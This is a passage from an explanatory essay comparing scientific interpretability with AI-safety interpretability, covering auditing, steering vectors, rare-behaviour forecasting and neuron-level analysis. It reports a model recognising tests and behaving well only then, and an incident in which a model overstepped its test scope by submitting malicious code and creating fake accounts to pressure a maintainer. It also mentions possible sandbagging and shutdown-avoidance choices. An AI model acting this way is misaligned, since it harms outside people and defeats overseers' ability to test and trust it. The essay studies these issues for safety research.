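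Anyone can read each step of the proof, so it isn't a black box either. But a proof can be too long to read in full. Someone reading one line a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 100 years to read a proof of 12 million lines. A proof of 120,000 lines would take one year, but a reader who checked every line could still finish without knowing the main idea, just as someone can read all of GraphCast's parameters without understanding its forecasts.

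Mathematicians can therefore have a correct proof and still lack the understanding they wanted from it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and colleagues (2026) say that solving a major problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

Once a computer has checked a theorem, mathematicians can rely on it in other proofs, whether or not anyone understands why it is true. But the check doesn't give them an idea they can use elsewhere. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as something a learner can use to solve a task. By that standard, mathematicians have learned from a proof when they can use its ideas on other problems.

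## How scientific demands compare with interpretability in AI safety

AI safety is the field that tries to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Its researchers want to learn about the network itself, whereas scientists usually explain a network to learn about something else, such as storms or proteins. Most safety researchers study language models. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing software, with little supervision.

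### What safety researchers want to know

A language model's aims come from training that rewards high-scoring outputs, not from anyone writing them down. A model that scores well for honesty may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned to produce whatever graders accept as honest. Both would score the same in training but could behave very differently when nobody can check their answers. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that because people can't see a model's internal mechanisms, they can't reliably predict harmful actions or rule them out. He adds that the same opacity makes it hard to find firm evidence that the risk is real.

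Many safety researchers therefore work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal parts and how they produce its outputs. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), an auditor might use it to find signs of deception inside a model whose answers all look honest, and a developer might use it to predict how a model will act in situations that no test covers. To do this, researchers would divide the network into parts, work out what each part does, and test whether the description is right. In such tests, the circuits that researchers have found (sets of parts that supposedly carry out one task) often reproduce the full model's behaviour poorly.

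Sharkey and colleagues also describe a scientific use, "microscope AI", in which people train a network on data and then study the network to learn about the data. Science and AI safety use the same tools but have different requirements.

| | Explaining a weather or protein model | Explaining a language model for safety |
|---|---|---|
| What the explanation is about | Usually nature | The model |
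| What can check it | Measurements of nature | Experiments on the model, and models with planted aims |
| Effect of a test on behaviour | None | The model may behave differently |
| Edge cases that matter | Rare events in nature | Rare misconduct by the model |
| Understanding needed | Enough to support a claim about nature | Enough to find, fix or rule out a behaviour |

### When an account of the model is enough

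Oh and Jin argue that a faithful explanation of a model does not establish a claim about nature. A safety auditor seldom needs such a claim. For example, an auditor who shows that a model answers honestly only when its activations represent that it is being watched already has a reason not to release the model.

An auditor can also test claims more directly than a scientist who uses a model to study nature. Gu and Last could reduce convection in GraphCast but not in a real storm, whereas an auditor's claims are about the language model itself, so they can change its activations and rerun it a thousand times from the same starting point.

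The auditor has no independent measurement of the answer. A thermometer can show that a temperature forecast was wrong, but no instrument measures a model's goals. To get round this, Marks and colleagues used extra training to give a model a hidden goal, and other researchers, who didn't know what it was, practised finding it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend exercises of this kind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. As with a shortcut planted in training images, a planted goal may be easier to find than one that emerged in ordinary training.

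The contrast with science no longer holds when a safety researcher generalises from one model to others. Nobody designed the mechanisms inside language models, so Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare studying these models to biology rather than engineering. A researcher might examine one open model and conclude that language models in general store facts in a certain way. That conclusion goes beyond the model examined, just as a meteorologist's claim about storms goes beyond GraphCast, so the researcher needs evidence from other models.

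Feature labels cause a similar problem, as they did for GraphCast. A feature that is active whenever a model gives false answers in a test might represent deception, fiction or guesswork. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

Scientists sometimes need no more than an auditor does. A doctor who learned that a COVID-19 detector relied on side markers had enough reason not to use it, without needing a new theory of lung disease.

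### Models that respond to being tested

GraphCast gives the same forecast for a given input whether or not anyone is scoring it, because the input contains nothing about the purpose of the run. A language model's input is text, which often contains signs that it comes from a test, such as an implausibly tidy scenario or an oddly convenient chance to misbehave.

Anthropic had this problem with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda and colleagues recount that the model's rate of misconduct on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations. Researchers can make such a vector by running the model on two prompts that differ in a single respect, here whether the situation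 is a test, and taking the difference between the activations. When the team subtracted the vector, the measured rate of misconduct rose to about 8%.

The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the vector only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests. It could also be lower, if the intervention caused some of the bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

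Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test, but an incident in July 2026 raised the worry that a model may behave worse when it treats a situation as unreal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

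In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model's written reasoning often contained invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. UK AISI reports that telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attacks.

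If a mistaken belief had caused the attacks, correcting it should have made them rarer. The written reasoning therefore seems to be an unfaithful explanation, like a heat map that highlights something the network doesn't use. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the replays really were simulations and the model may have discounted what it was told. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

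Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. Test results alone can't settle this, because a model that always behaves well will get the same score as one that behaves well only in tests it recognises. Similarly, testing on X-rays couldn't show whether a network was using signs of disease or the patient's position.

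Test recognition is in effect a shortcut, so the problem is not entirely new to science. But it is harder to avoid than other shortcuts. Testing at a new hospital may break the link between a side marker and a diagnosis, but any new test may contain the cue, because the cue is whatever marks it as a test. Researchers can, however, try to remove the cue from inside the model, as Lindsey's team did.

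A model could also pass a sabotage test because it was not confident that sabotage would succeed. In an earlier account of its tests, UK AISI noted that sophisticated models might hold back in this way and that its methods might not catch them. Reading what a model writes while it works may also become less helpful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as one reason to inspect activations directly.

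### Rare events and rare misconduct

The rate of misconduct depends on which situations one counts. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of AISI's runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by contrast, describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for other cases in which Claude models had broken into outsiders' systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

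A rate of one in 120 million is weak evidence about the next agent, since most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. In all four incidents, a configuration error had connected the model to the internet, although it had been told that it was in a simulation without access. A meteorologist has the same difficulty judging a weather model whose record comes mostly from mild weather.

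Misconduct by an AI model is also easier to overlook than extreme weather. Weather stations measure record heat whether or not a model forecast it. But Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set from runs that also had internet access, and the fourth incident was in that set.

How much an AI model is used also affects how often it fails. If a company's model answers ten times as many requests, a rare failure has ten times as many chances to occur, whereas issuing more weather forecasts does not make heatwaves more frequent. Someone who wants a harmful answer can also keep trying.

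### A method from flood statistics

Dam engineers may need to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in a thousand years from only a century of records. They use extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, which the statistician Emil Gumbel applied to floods in the 1940s. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) brought the theory into AI safety, using it to forecast a model's worst behaviour over many more requests than they had tested.

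A language model's output is partly random, so it may occasionally give a harmful answer to a request it usually refuses. Jones and colleagues call the chance of this the request's elicitation probability, p. Measuring p gives much more information than recording whether one answer was harmful. After 1,000 harmless answers, the failure rate could still be about 0.3%, and the answers don't help predict later failures. Measuring p for 1,000 requests shows how quickly the highest values rise as more requests are tested.

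The forecast has four steps.

1. Measure p for each test request.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one find the fraction of requests, 1/n, that scored at least as high.
4. Fit the straight line log(1/n) = aψ + b to these ten points, and extend it to larger n.

Extreme value theory explains the straight line. For many distributions, the logarithm of the fraction above a high score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Every tenfold increase in the number of requests then multiplies −log₁₀ p by the same factor.

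Suppose that among 1,000 requests, the tenth-highest p is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. For simplicity, the table uses the line through only these two points. The factor is 4/6, or 2/3.

| Number of requests | −log₁₀ p for the worst request | p for the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

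No request in the test came close to working reliably, yet the forecast is that one in 100,000 would work after about 60 tries. Small probabilities also add up. The chance of at least one harmful output over n requests is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which for a million requests with a p of one in a million each is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance to check forecasts from small samples against the true values. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst p among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the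 worst p 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on extremes. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

For most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. The researchers also ran a smaller test in which they sampled whole answers and looked for a key word. In that test, three-quarters of their forecasts of when the worst p would exceed 50% were correct.

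They then forecast misaligned actions, using multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own data elsewhere. The requests were 100,000 instructions for setting up an assistant. In cases where no tested instruction had made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecast of the worst p was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. This advantage is modest, and a model's choice between two written options may not reflect what it would do as an agent.

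Like conformal prediction, the method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, but attackers change their requests when the old ones fail. Jones and colleagues also never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond their sample. And if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the values of p that researchers measure do not apply in use. Dam engineers face the first problem, because the climate changes, but not the last, because measuring a river does not change how it behaves.

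### Reading single neurons

Understanding a model by looking inside it requires parts that people can interpret. A network's neurons, the units in its layers that each produce a single number, long seemed unsuitable because the same neuron responded to unrelated things. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely for that reason. Several studies from 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early.

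Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main role when positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and standards, and those differences account for part of the improvement. Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one role. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

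Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire applied a stricter standard by testing whether a description of a neuron predicts what the neuron does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given only a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This figure overstates how good the descriptions are, because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a perfect simulation could have repaired.

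Tigges and colleagues also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so an auditor might safely ignore most of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed, which matters more to someone who has to read them, rose about twentyfold.

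Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. They used the J-lens, a method for reading out the concepts in a model's middle layers, which relies on gradients averaged over many positions in text (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel, although these inputs look unrelated.

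By this measure, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were still spread over many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistent result, that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Tracing a behaviour through neurons therefore need not involve more parts than tracing it through autoencoder features.

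It is uncertain whether this helps scientists. MacMillan and Ouellette found that the best single activation in GraphCast was almost useless for identifying cyclones. But they examined the numbers that pass between GraphCast's layers, whereas the new studies examine units inside the layers, so the GraphCast result doesn't rule out readable neurons in weather models.

Neurons are useful for safety work but not yet better than the alternatives. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), they generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that extra training had hidden in a model. They helped show, too, that most of the methods tested for removing hazardous knowledge appear only to hide it, which a test of the model's answers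 could easily miss.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that a central reason for studying a model's mechanisms was to anticipate its behaviour in unexpected situations. Predicting a neuron's activity on ordinary text is a much easier task. A safety researcher therefore faces the same question as a forecaster with a new kind of storm, which is whether a description that holds on familiar inputs will hold on unfamiliar ones.

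### How much understanding is enough

Many researchers hoped for years to reverse-engineer whole networks, but Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind have given this up as their main aim. They now start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest method first. Their leading example is Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers had only a very incomplete account of how the model recognised tests, and a steering vector from one pair of prompts worked better than anything built on sparse autoencoders.

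The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations, which was a poor measure of their usefulness. When the researchers tried them on practical tasks, they expected detectors built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly did not. The researchers still consider autoencoders a powerful way to discover things nobody thought to look for.

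Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

One commenter on the DeepMind post objects to the change, arguing that the uses of the greatest discoveries were nearly impossible to foresee, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work by its effects within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* likewise criticises judging interpretability by a chosen practical measure. Nanda and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism by noting that a practical task can itself test understanding, for example by asking researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving.

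The pragmatic case is strong for problems in existing models, because researchers can see whether a fix works. It is weaker for future models, because a safety researcher needs some idea of why the fix for Sonnet 4.5 worked before expecting it to work on a very different model. This is close to what a scientist needs from a theory.

How much of a model an auditor needs to explain also depends on whether the aim is to find a danger or to rule one out. An auditor who finds a single deceptive mechanism has reason to stop a release, even if the rest of the model is unexplained. Finding none is much less informative, because if 2–4% of the model's neurons are still unexplained, a deceptive mechanism could be among them, or in a combination of neurons that each look harmless.
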